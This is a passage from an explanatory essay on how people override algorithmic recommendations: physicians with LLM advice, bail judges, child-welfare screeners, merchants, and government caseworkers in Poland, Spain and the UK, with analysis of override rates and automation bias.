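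Showing people how far to trust each recommendation has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second trial by Qazi and colleagues reported in 2026, randomised 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. Both diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

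The interval is wide enough to include an effect too small to matter, and the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so its results don't show which one helped. The rating averaged those of three language models from different families, so the physicians were in effect getting a second automated opinion. That may be a good way to catch errors, but it works only if those models detect the first one's errors. If they make the same error, the physician sees a green light next to a bad recommendation and has even less reason to check.

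None of the physician trials described here randomised whether physicians formed their own view before seeing the recommendation. The blood-disease study comes closest, since its physicians all committed to an answer first, and some still did worse after seeing a biased answer. The study had no group that saw the recommendation first, so it can't show whether committing first protected them at all. An inexpensive trial could settle this by giving two groups the same flawed recommendations and asking only one group to answer first.

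### When deferring is reasonable

One objection to calling all of this bias is that people may do best by following a system that is usually better than they are, and accepting that it will sometimes be wrong. The evidence supports this objection. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the language model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources, yet physicians who had access to it barely improved. They may have deferred to it too little. The Italian and German professionals lost money by trusting their own judgment.

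Of the 40 mammograms that included errors, 28 came with a correct suggestion, so a reader who followed every suggestion would have scored 70%. At the accuracy rates in the table above, inexperienced readers would have scored about 62% and very experienced readers about 71%. The inexperienced readers accepted most of the wrong suggestions and also rejected enough correct ones that following every suggestion would have been better for their patients, at least if all errors are equally serious.

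The objection is weaker for the flight students. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong, so anyone who saw a conflict should have followed the gauge. Not looking is also hard to defend, even though checking took effort and the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. Students without the aid caught 97% of the events that it failed to announce, so checking was well within the students' ability, and those who skipped it gained nothing measurable on their other task.

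Whether it is reasonable to defer therefore depends on what the operator can see that the recommender cannot. A junior radiologist looking at the same image as a more accurate system may have nothing to add, but Hart had relevant information from seeing the catheter.

The case for deferring also depends on how often the recommender is wrong, and the experiments are a poor guide to that. Their recommenders were wrong on 12% of events, 30% of mammograms and half of the diagnostic cases, because studying rarer errors would have required far more participants. If errors are rarer in practice, deferring is easier to justify, but people may also catch a smaller share of the errors that occur, because someone who has seen a thousand correct recommendations has had little reason to keep checking.

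## Whether overrides improved decisions in bail, child protection and retail

Economists and computer scientists have done field studies of whether overrides improve decisions by bail judges, child-welfare workers and retail merchants. Experiments with planted errors mostly cannot show this, because operators making real decisions may have information about a case that the recommender lacks. In the field studies, the effect of overrides varied by setting and, among bail judges, from one judge to the next.

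### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

A bail judge in the United States decides whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence) and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

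A judge who overrides the algorithm because she is willing to accept more risk than its designers has not necessarily made a worse prediction. To separate accuracy from attitudes to risk, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The measure is a simple difference:

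Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)

*M*(judge) is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and *M*(algorithm) is the rate among the equally large group the algorithm would have released. A positive Δ means the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking made her decisions less accurate.

*M*(algorithm) is hard to calculate because judges detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, since judges presumably detained them for reasons related to risk.

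To deal with this, the researchers used the judges' shifts. Among people arrested at about the same time and place, defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar groups. If a judge had released every defendant before her whom the algorithm would release, the misconduct rate among them would be a fair estimate of the rate for all such defendants. Few judges released all of them, but many came close. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate in this group, fitted a straight line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This method gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. By repeating it with different score cut-offs, the researchers could estimate what the misconduct rate would be if the algorithm released the same share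 of defendants as each judge.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 percentage points) and about 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery releasing the same share of defendants, but this figure is much less certain (standard error 14 points). The 90–10 split also appears in the abstract of the journal version.

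The paper claims that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%, but the number of incidents would still rise. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. If they had released all 1,000, about 147 would have done so. The city would have about 15 more incidents and 170 fewer people in jail, a tradeoff many people would accept.

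The main result also assumes that judges are only trying to prevent misconduct. The law in this city requires them to do that, but a judge who released a man so that he could keep his job would still count as inaccurate if the man later missed a hearing. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated social cost, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they split the cases by the defendant's race, age, education or the severity of the charge, at least 74% did worse in every group. These checks make it unlikely that different priorities explain most of the gap.

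### What the better judges used

Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between a judge's performance and how often the judge overrode the algorithm, which fits the earlier arithmetic on why an override rate cannot measure quality. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict performance either. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

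The better judges also seem to have used the algorithm's own inputs, such as age and prior arrests, in much the same way as the weaker judges. The researchers trained models to imitate each group's decisions using only those inputs. The two models performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the two groups differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

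Angelova and colleagues use the term "private information" for information that the judge has but the algorithm does not use. Judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing and before speaking to the defendant, so they usually had no chance to notice something in person, the way Hart noticed the catheter. Much of the private information was in the same report as the risk score: the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charge, and any warning that a pretrial officer had added.

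The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, which did little to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, both of which did predict misconduct. They set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. The better judges made more use of supervision and of drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones placed less weight on demographic factors, especially race, and more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

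These differences may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. The weaker judges' misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and the researchers' imitation models accounted for only about 1 point of this, even with the private information from the reports added. The "high-skill" group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members probably do worse too. As a group, though, they lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm.

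The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant before them. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, while the better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Across all the judges, misconduct among released defendants did not fall noticeably after such a case, so the extra detentions seem to have done little to select riskier people.

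### A randomised trial in Dane County

An algorithm may rank defendants well and still give poor recommendations if its designers set the threshold for detention too high or too low. This may explain why a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a more favourable picture of judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases involving the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores pretrial risk from age and criminal history. A formula uses these scores to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the tool's output.

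Randomisation gives a neat way around the missing outcomes. If a judge is too lenient, the error is visible because the person commits misconduct after release. If she is too harsh, nobody learns how the person would have behaved with a signature bond. Let *a* be the share of all arrestees who get a signature bond and commit misconduct, and *b* the share who get one and do not. Let *q* be the share who would not commit misconduct if everyone got a signature bond. The harsh errors are then *q* − *b*, and the judge's total error rate is:

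*a* + (*q* − *b*)

Nobody knows *q*, but randomisation makes it the same on average whether or not the judge saw the recommendation. When researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, *q* cancels out and leaves only shares they can count.

| Share of cases | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
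| Judge chose cash bail, tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| All cash bail decisions | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it somewhat more often, but the share of people facing cash bail hardly changed, and the error rate did not change significantly. The researchers found no clear evidence that the judge was good at picking which recommendations to reject, either when the tool recommended cash bail or when it did not.

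The tool alone would have done worse than the judge on some measures. It decided no cases alone in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower bounds on its performance. They could still conclude that it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, particularly on non-white arrestees.

This result can be consistent with the finding that an algorithm did better than 90% of judges, because the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as given. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. New violent offences occurred in only 5% of cases, so if the purpose of cash bail is to prevent violence, requiring it from more than a third of arrestees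 will often be unnecessary. In many of the overrides, the Dane County judge may therefore have been correcting a threshold that was too strict, which would not have required special insight into individual defendants.

The two studies also used different tools in different places, and the Dane County figures come from interim data. The case for preferring the judge to the tool also depends on how one weighs the errors, and is strongest for someone who considers unnecessary cash bail a serious harm. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), likewise found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It found suggestive evidence that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

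Newer work may help to separate these explanations. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial of the same tool in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with recommendations and the algorithm alone. The researchers could see all the information that judges had when they decided, including the affidavits setting out the grounds for arrest, so they can account for reasons behind a decision that a list of prior convictions would not show.

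### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would later have to leave home was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could decline to investigate such a case only with a supervisor's approval.

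The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool wrong inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, since researchers could not ethically have given workers wrong scores about children on purpose. The fault changed the scores but not what the caller said or the other records workers could open. The researchers could recalculate the score the tool should have shown and compare it with the one it did show. If workers had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not that score was right.

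Child protection workers were more likely to override the tool when it was wrong. They overrode 43% of the labels that mistakenly made an investigation mandatory, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. They did so even though overrides needed a supervisor's approval, which suggests that an approval step can leave workers real control if supervisors are willing to agree.

The difference was much larger when the score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations support their judgement. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and showed a clear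 pattern only in the highest range.

Workers investigated different calls after the tool was introduced, though the share they investigated stayed at about 45%. Among cases that met the tool's criteria for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The share of investigated cases that social workers accepted for services also rose, from 18% to 21%. Workers seem to have taken useful information from the score while still checking it against other evidence.

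This result may not hold elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the fault was unusually easy to work around, because it often made the tool read a family's past records as zero while workers could still see the real history in the county's data system. If the model had instead given too much weight to some factor, workers could not have looked up the correct answer on another screen. Second, these workers had learned to assess calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers who start after its introduction may not develop the same skill.

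"Wrong" here also means only that the score differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. Even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a family. Most of the errors were small, so many of the families mistakenly given a mandatory label were probably still at fairly high risk, and investigating them was not necessarily a mistake. The study is therefore good evidence that workers noticed some faulty scores, but weaker evidence about how many children their overrides protected.

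### Merchants and algorithm aversion

In a retail field experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*) varied whether merchants could override an automated tool. Overrides reduced profit by about 6% on average, but increased it for products in the growth stage. This is probably because the tool had little sales history to learn from for these products, while merchants may have known why demand was rising. For an established product, past sales already reflect much of what a merchant knows.

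Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding in hiring, from a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who overrode recommendations more often made worse hires.

One reason people override too often is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied in a series of experiments. In some of them, participants used admissions data to forecast how well MBA students would do. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of this research, people who see an algorithm make mistakes may then prefer human judgement, even when the evidence in front of them clearly shows that the algorithm is more accurate. They seem to lose trust more slowly in a person who makes the same number of mistakes.

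Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also found that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they may adjust its output, even slightly. People will knowingly give up some accuracy for some control. An employer may therefore have a reason to allow overrides even if they make decisions slightly worse. In an invented example, staff make errors in 20% of cases on their own, the tool makes errors in 10%, and small adjustments by staff raise the tool's error rate to 12%. If half of the staff refuse to use a tool they cannot adjust, the average error rate is 15%, compared with 12% if everyone uses the adjustable version. The benefit disappears if staff would have used the fixed version anyway.

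De-Arteaga and colleagues note that findings of aversion and automation bias, which may seem contradictory, come mostly from different kinds of task. Studies of automation bias usually involve diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the right answer, as the flight students could by looking at a gauge. Studies of aversion usually involve forecasts. Even the best forecast of whether a defendant will miss court or a product will sell is often wrong, because the outcome depends on things that have not happened yet. An operator who treats every failed forecast as a sign of a bad tool will keep finding reasons to override it.

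### Unequal use of discretion

Overrides can also affect some groups subject to these decisions more than others. The clearest evidence comes from Kentucky, which in June 2011 began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could already see the risk levels, so the main change for these defendants was the recommendation. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared them with high-risk defendants, for whom judges received no recommendation before or after the reform.

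Before the reform, judges allowed release without money bail for about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. The new recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, and Albright estimates that this would have produced a 3.3-point gap even if every judge had followed the recommendations exactly. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so judges' discretion accounts for about 6 points, or nearly two-thirds of it.

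Most of this difference arose because judges who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation for defendants of any race, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed for differences between judges, the racial gap in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A review of one judge's overrides might therefore find nothing unfair, even though overrides across the state had made outcomes less equal.

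The study compares defendants with the same risk score but does not test whether the overrides prevented misconduct. It is also a working paper, and a later version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) focuses on the overall effect and does not list a section on race. The later version puts the increase in lenient decisions for borderline cases at 30–40%, down from 50%, because some judges may not have looked at the risk levels until the reform required it.

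Both versions suggest that judges respond to the risk of blame. If a released defendant commits a violent offence, a judge who followed a recommendation to release him can share the blame with the legislators who created it, but a judge who overrode a recommendation to detain him cannot. This makes overriding risky for judges even when no employer is counting overrides. Albright suggests that the recommendations may have offered judges less political protection in more racially diverse places, which would help explain why those judges followed them less.

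Kentucky also shows how far free overrides can weaken a reform. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67% after the state made risk assessment mandatory. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. Protecting overrides means accepting that some operators will use that protection to return to their old habits.

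People do not always use discretion unequally across racial groups. In Allegheny County, workers investigated more of the highest-risk cases after the county introduced the tool, for both Black and white children, and the increase was slightly larger for white children. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities than it would have. But in reaction to violent arrests, judges in that city lowered release rates by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants.

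### Skill and feedback

Since some people's overrides help and others' do harm, an obvious policy is to let only skilled operators override. Skill does seem to last. Angelova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between each judge's performance in the first and second halves of her cases, after allowing for statistical noise.

Skilled operators are hard to identify. The judges in the study averaged about 600 cases each. Angelova and colleagues had court records of what happened to everyone the judges released, but still considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to be reliable. Few employers will have better data on a nurse or a dispatcher. An employer who disciplined people based on such estimates would probably punish some who were better than the recommender.

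Developers can also improve the recommender by adding useful private information to the model when it is already in a written report, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. This would remove the need for some overrides, but it would not help with facts that arrive too late or occur too rarely for a model to learn from, such as the closed bridge in the dispatcher's case.

Employers could also help operators learn which of their reasons for overriding are good. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which people they released went on to commit misconduct. They also suggest telling judges to ignore race and to consider a defendant's finances before setting money bail. They tested neither suggestion, and a judge who hears only about releases that ended in misconduct may become harsher without becoming more accurate. In Allegheny County, workers could learn more from an investigation,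 which might show whether a family needed help, but they too would hear little about many of the calls they had screened out.

Public pressure is a poor substitute for feedback. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so the pressure did not make their use of the algorithm noticeably more effective.

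## Government caseworkers in Poland, Spain and the UK who could override

The bail judges overrode their algorithm in 18% of cases, but staff in some other public offices override much less often. Polish job-centre clerks reportedly refused the computer's result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, and Spanish police officers reportedly change about 1 in 20 of the risk scores they receive. These low rates may mean that the software is really making the decisions, as critics argue, or that staff accept most recommendations because most of them are right. Knowing what each system allowed staff to reject, and what consequences they faced for doing so, helps in judging between these explanations.

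| | Poland: profiling of unemployed people | Spain: VioGén | UK: IPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software proposes | One of three profiles | One of five risk levels | The next immigration action to consider |
| What staff can do | Accept or refuse the profile | Raise the level, but not lower it | Accept or reject the recommendation |
| What an override may cost | Time, and trouble with a supervisor | Police protection for more women | A written explanation, according to critics |
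| Reported override rate | Just under 1% | About 5% | Unknown |

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

In 2014 the Polish government reformed its public employment service, which runs job centres in almost 350 towns and cities and could not afford to help everyone who registered. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes the profiling system introduced with the reform. It was written by Jędrzej Niklas, who had co-written a report on the system for Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group. Clerks recorded eight of 24 data points when a person registered, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, and the rest in an interview at the computer. The interview questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to match each answer to an option on a list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. According to GISWatch, each entry carried a score from 0 to 8, and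 the final calculation determined the person's profile.

The profile in turn determined what help the person could apply for.

- **Profile I** was for educated, active people who would probably find a job quickly. They could get money to start a business or vouchers for training. Between 2% and 5% of unemployed people were in this group.
- **Profile II** was for people who might lack skills or education but whom the service considered promising. About two-thirds were in this group, and they could apply for the widest range of help.
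- **Profile III** was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic disease, disability or addiction, about 30% of the total. In theory they could apply for some help, but job centres offered them little in practice. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* goes further, and describes this group as formally excluded from most programmes for getting people back into work.

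A clerk who accepted a mistaken profile III could therefore cost someone most of the available support.

Once the software had calculated a profile, the clerk could accept or refuse it. The labour ministry originally intended the tool to advise staff, who would have the final say, but it also wanted job centres to standardise their decisions more. Early statistics suggested that clerks refused just under 1 in 100 profiles. According to AlgorithmWatch, this was mostly because they had no time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

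That average hides differences between offices. In many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Staff sometimes adjusted decisions to match what the unemployed person expected. Some of this discretion may never have been recorded as an override. The clerk chose which of the 22 options best matched a person's answer, so she could influence the profile before the software calculated it and then accept the result.

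Unemployed people had even less control. The law gave them no right to find out how the system had assessed them, to challenge its decision or to demand that a person intervene. Panoptykon obtained the interview questions and scoring rules through freedom-of-information requests and a court case, and published them. This helped people understand the system and some of them to game it.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The rules scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said that the system should change, although staff almost never refused its individual results. The Human Rights Commissioner brought a narrower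 legal objection to the Constitutional Court, arguing that parliament should have specified which data the tool could use instead of leaving this to the government. The court ruled in 2018 that the arrangement was unconstitutional, and the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

### Raising a risk score in Spain

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will do so again. When a woman files a complaint, officers fill in a questionnaire with her answers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, the questions cover the severity of earlier assaults, including any use of weapons, and characteristics of the aggressor, such as jealousy or drug addiction. They also cover the woman's vulnerability, for example whether she is pregnant or depends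 on him financially. A formula turns the answers into a score. A news report in the AI Incident Database lists the five levels as "unappreciated" (negligible), low, medium, high and extreme. A woman whose risk is rated medium or higher has a right to police protection.

Police officers may raise a woman's risk level but not lower it. This makes sense if the main concern is to avoid leaving her in danger, because wrongly lowering the level could lead to her death, while wrongly raising it mostly wastes police time. However, officers also cannot correct levels that are too high, even when the error diverts protection from women who need it more.

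The restriction also makes the override rate harder to interpret. Suppose that VioGén rated 5% of women too low and 10% too high. Officers with perfect judgement would raise the scores that were too low but have to accept those that were too high, so they would accept 95% of all scores. An observer who saw only that figure might conclude that they were not thinking for themselves.

Almost every source gives the figure for VioGén as 95%. AlgorithmWatch traces it to a 2014 study. Officials gave the New York Times the same figure a decade later, according to the newspaper's investigation, which The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure also appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an audit by Eticas, an organisation that investigates the ethical impact of technology. These may all be repetitions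 of one old measurement, so they should not count as independent measurements.

Eticas argues that because a woman's protection depends on her score, officers who accept the score so often are leaving the decision to an algorithm. According to an account of the audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raise scores even less often when they feel overworked. The interior ministry welcomed the auditors' offers of a free internal audit but did not act on them, and the auditors then worked from outside the system. They acknowledge that their sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

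Much of the criticism of VioGén concerns women who died after receiving a low score. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed, according to government figures in The Star. The New York Times looked at a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Interior ministry figures show that about 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score have reported further harm.

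The figure of 55 out of 98 does not show that a low score is usually wrong. If, say, 90% of all women who filed complaints had negligible or low scores, and 56% of the killings were in that group, their risk of being killed would still be about one-seventh that of women with higher scores. VioGén could therefore be good at ranking women by risk and still place most of the eventual victims below the level at which police protection begins. This is partly a problem of where to set the threshold, as with the cash bail recommendations in Dane County.

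Officers could have raised any of those 55 scores. Whether they should have depends on whether they had evidence of danger that the questionnaire missed, as Hart did when he saw the catheter. A count of deaths by risk level doesn't show whether they had such evidence.

One reply to VioGén's critics, quoted in the AI Incident Database, cites the more than five million risk evaluations carried out since 2007. Comparing that total with the 247 killings, at about 20,000 evaluations for each, makes VioGén look better than it should, because police assess many women more than once and most women would have survived whatever score they received. A better defence would show how many women at serious risk VioGén had correctly identified.

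López-Ossorio, one of VioGén's developers, defended the tool to ABC News, saying that officers with a lot of experience using it tend to trust it and that it significantly reduces the bias in professionals' subjective judgements. The auditors also worry about bias, and warn that without clear instructions on when officers should intervene, a woman's score may depend on which officer files her case. So even on the critics' account, more overrides would not necessarily make the system fairer. The interior ministry has since introduced VioGén 2, and the figures on killings and acceptance concern the earlier version.

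### Unequal effort in the Home Office

The Home Office, which runs the UK's immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases staff should work on next. The tool uses rules to search immigration records for cases that meet certain conditions, and recommends an action to consider. Managers can narrow the results to fit their priorities. A member of staff then accepts the recommendation if the action seems appropriate, or rejects it if not.

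*Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that officials using IPIC have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with demanding targets and a backlog of cases may therefore approve recommendations without examining them. It spent a year trying to obtain documents about IPIC, and its account of these rules rests on its own reading of internal documents that the Home Office disclosed.

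The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that accepting a recommendation does not put the action into effect, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system.

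This is consistent with the claim that rejecting takes more work, because officials can be free to reject as many recommendations as they like and still lack time to explain each one. The second step, entering the action in another system, could be a useful safeguard if someone reconsiders the case at that point, but if the official who accepted the recommendation just copies it across, the step adds work without any new judgement.

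A small calculation shows how extra effort can affect a decision. Let *p* be the probability, in an official's own estimate, that a recommendation is wrong. Suppose she would spend up to *B* minutes to correct a wrong recommendation and up to *H* minutes to avoid rejecting a right one, and that rejecting takes *k* minutes longer than accepting. She rejects the recommendation when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H* + *k*, or equivalently when:

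*p* > (*H* + *k*) / (*B* + *H*)

If *B* and *H* are both 20 minutes and rejecting takes no extra time, she rejects whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If she has to write a five-minute explanation, she needs to be 62.5% sure that it is wrong. If a backlog makes her time twice as valuable, so that *B* and *H* fall to 10 minutes, the same explanation raises the threshold to 75%. A form that seems harmless when staff have time can therefore prevent many more overrides when they are busy. Requiring an equally long explanation for acceptances would bring the threshold back to 50% but add work to every case.

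It is less clear that the different time limits discourage rejection, because an official may be more willing to reject a recommendation if she has longer to change her mind. But she has less time to undo a mistaken acceptance, which is the error more likely to harm a migrant. Privacy International says records in thousands of cases have had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. An official may discover such an error only after accepting the recommendation and starting work on the case.

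The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International says that the training materials refer to recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens living in the UK. The Home Office says that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and only suggests which case to prioritise. The commissioner accepted the Home Office's description, but he was ruling on whether it could withhold parts of the documents under freedom-of-information law, and did not have to decide whether officials' review of the recommendations was meaningful. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes the complaint that Privacy International filed with the same regulator on 18 August 2025 about the data processing behind IPIC and a second tool.

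### Explaining a low override rate

Staff might rarely override for at least five reasons, most of which fit the calculation above. With a good recommender, *p* is seldom high. Automation bias makes staff underestimate *p*, or stop looking for evidence that would raise it. Lack of time can have the same effect, because staff cannot investigate, and it also makes extra work a greater burden. Paperwork increases *k*. Fear of blame increases *H*, because an official who wrongly rejects a recommendation may suffer for it personally. Any of these could produce an override rate of 1%, and several could operate at once.

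The override rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors staff caught. If the recommender is wrong in a share *e* of cases and staff override a share *r* of all its recommendations, they catch at most *r*/*e* of the errors. Polish clerks who overrode 1% of profiles caught at most a tenth of the errors if 10% of profiles were wrong, but could have caught all of them if only 1% were wrong. A low override rate is therefore evidence of poor oversight only if there is separate evidence that the recommender makes many more errors than staff correct.

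The audit office's criticism and the job centres' own complaints make it unlikely that Polish clerks accepted over 99% of profiles simply because the profiles were good. It is still possible, since a clerk could agree that someone belonged in profile III and yet think the scheme useless because that profile offered so little help. More generally, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that outsiders often cannot tell whether the statistical models were applied correctly, because access to such algorithms is restricted.

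Automation bias is also unlikely to be the whole explanation in Poland, where clerks reportedly lacked time and feared their supervisors. A clerk who accepts a doubtful profile to avoid trouble doesn't necessarily believe it is right. But these reports don't show how much each reason contributed, and people may find it easier to blame their workload than to admit they stopped checking. It is unclear whether clerks also had to do extra paperwork to refuse a profile.

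The Spanish figures don't rule out any of the five explanations. Reported repeat harm was more common among women with a low score than among those with a negligible score, so the score seems to contain some useful information. Testing the higher levels in the same way would be harder because those women receive police protection, which may prevent the violence that VioGén predicted. The auditors' finding about overworked officers suggests that workload matters, while López-Ossorio's remark about trust is consistent with both a good recommender and automation bias. Officers also fill in the questionnaire themselves. If an officer's concerns about a woman already influence how he records her answers, he will have less reason to change the score afterwards.

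No override rate is available for IPIC, so we can't yet tell whether officials rarely override it. Privacy International has identified a plausible reason for officials to accept too many recommendations, but showing that they do would require data on their decisions. In reply to the original freedom-of-information request, the Home Office said that it checks all its data and rules every year using random samples. Such checks may find faulty rules, but they would not necessarily show how often officials accept a bad recommendation.

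Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County rejected about a third of their tool's mandatory labels, which shows that low override rates are not inevitable in government casework. But that figure covers only the highest-risk cases, so it is not directly comparable with the Polish or Spanish one.

Agencies could use fairly simple tests to distinguish between some of the explanations. They could ask experienced staff to decide again, without seeing the software's output, a random sample of cases where the recommendation was accepted. Frequent disagreement would count against the idea that staff accept recommendations because the software is nearly always right. The Home Office could drop the explanation requirement for a random half of its officials and see whether they reject more recommendations. Spanish police could let officers record that a score seems too high without lowering the woman's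 protection, which would reveal disagreements that go unrecorded under the present rule.

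## nH Predict: insurance staff allegedly disciplined for departing from a forecast

Patients suing UnitedHealth, one of the largest American health insurers, allege that the company set a numerical target for keeping stays in nursing facilities close to a software forecast, and that it disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the forecast. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has yet decided who is right. The allegation is more definite than the accounts from Poland, where clerks reportedly feared trouble with a supervisor if they refused a computer's profile, but nobody described a rule that punished them for it.

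### What the software forecasts and who can depart from it

The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits under contract with the American government. After leaving hospital, some patients need post-acute care, such as nursing and physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility. Medicare covers such a stay only if, among other things, the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only a facility can provide, so someone has to decide when that need ends.

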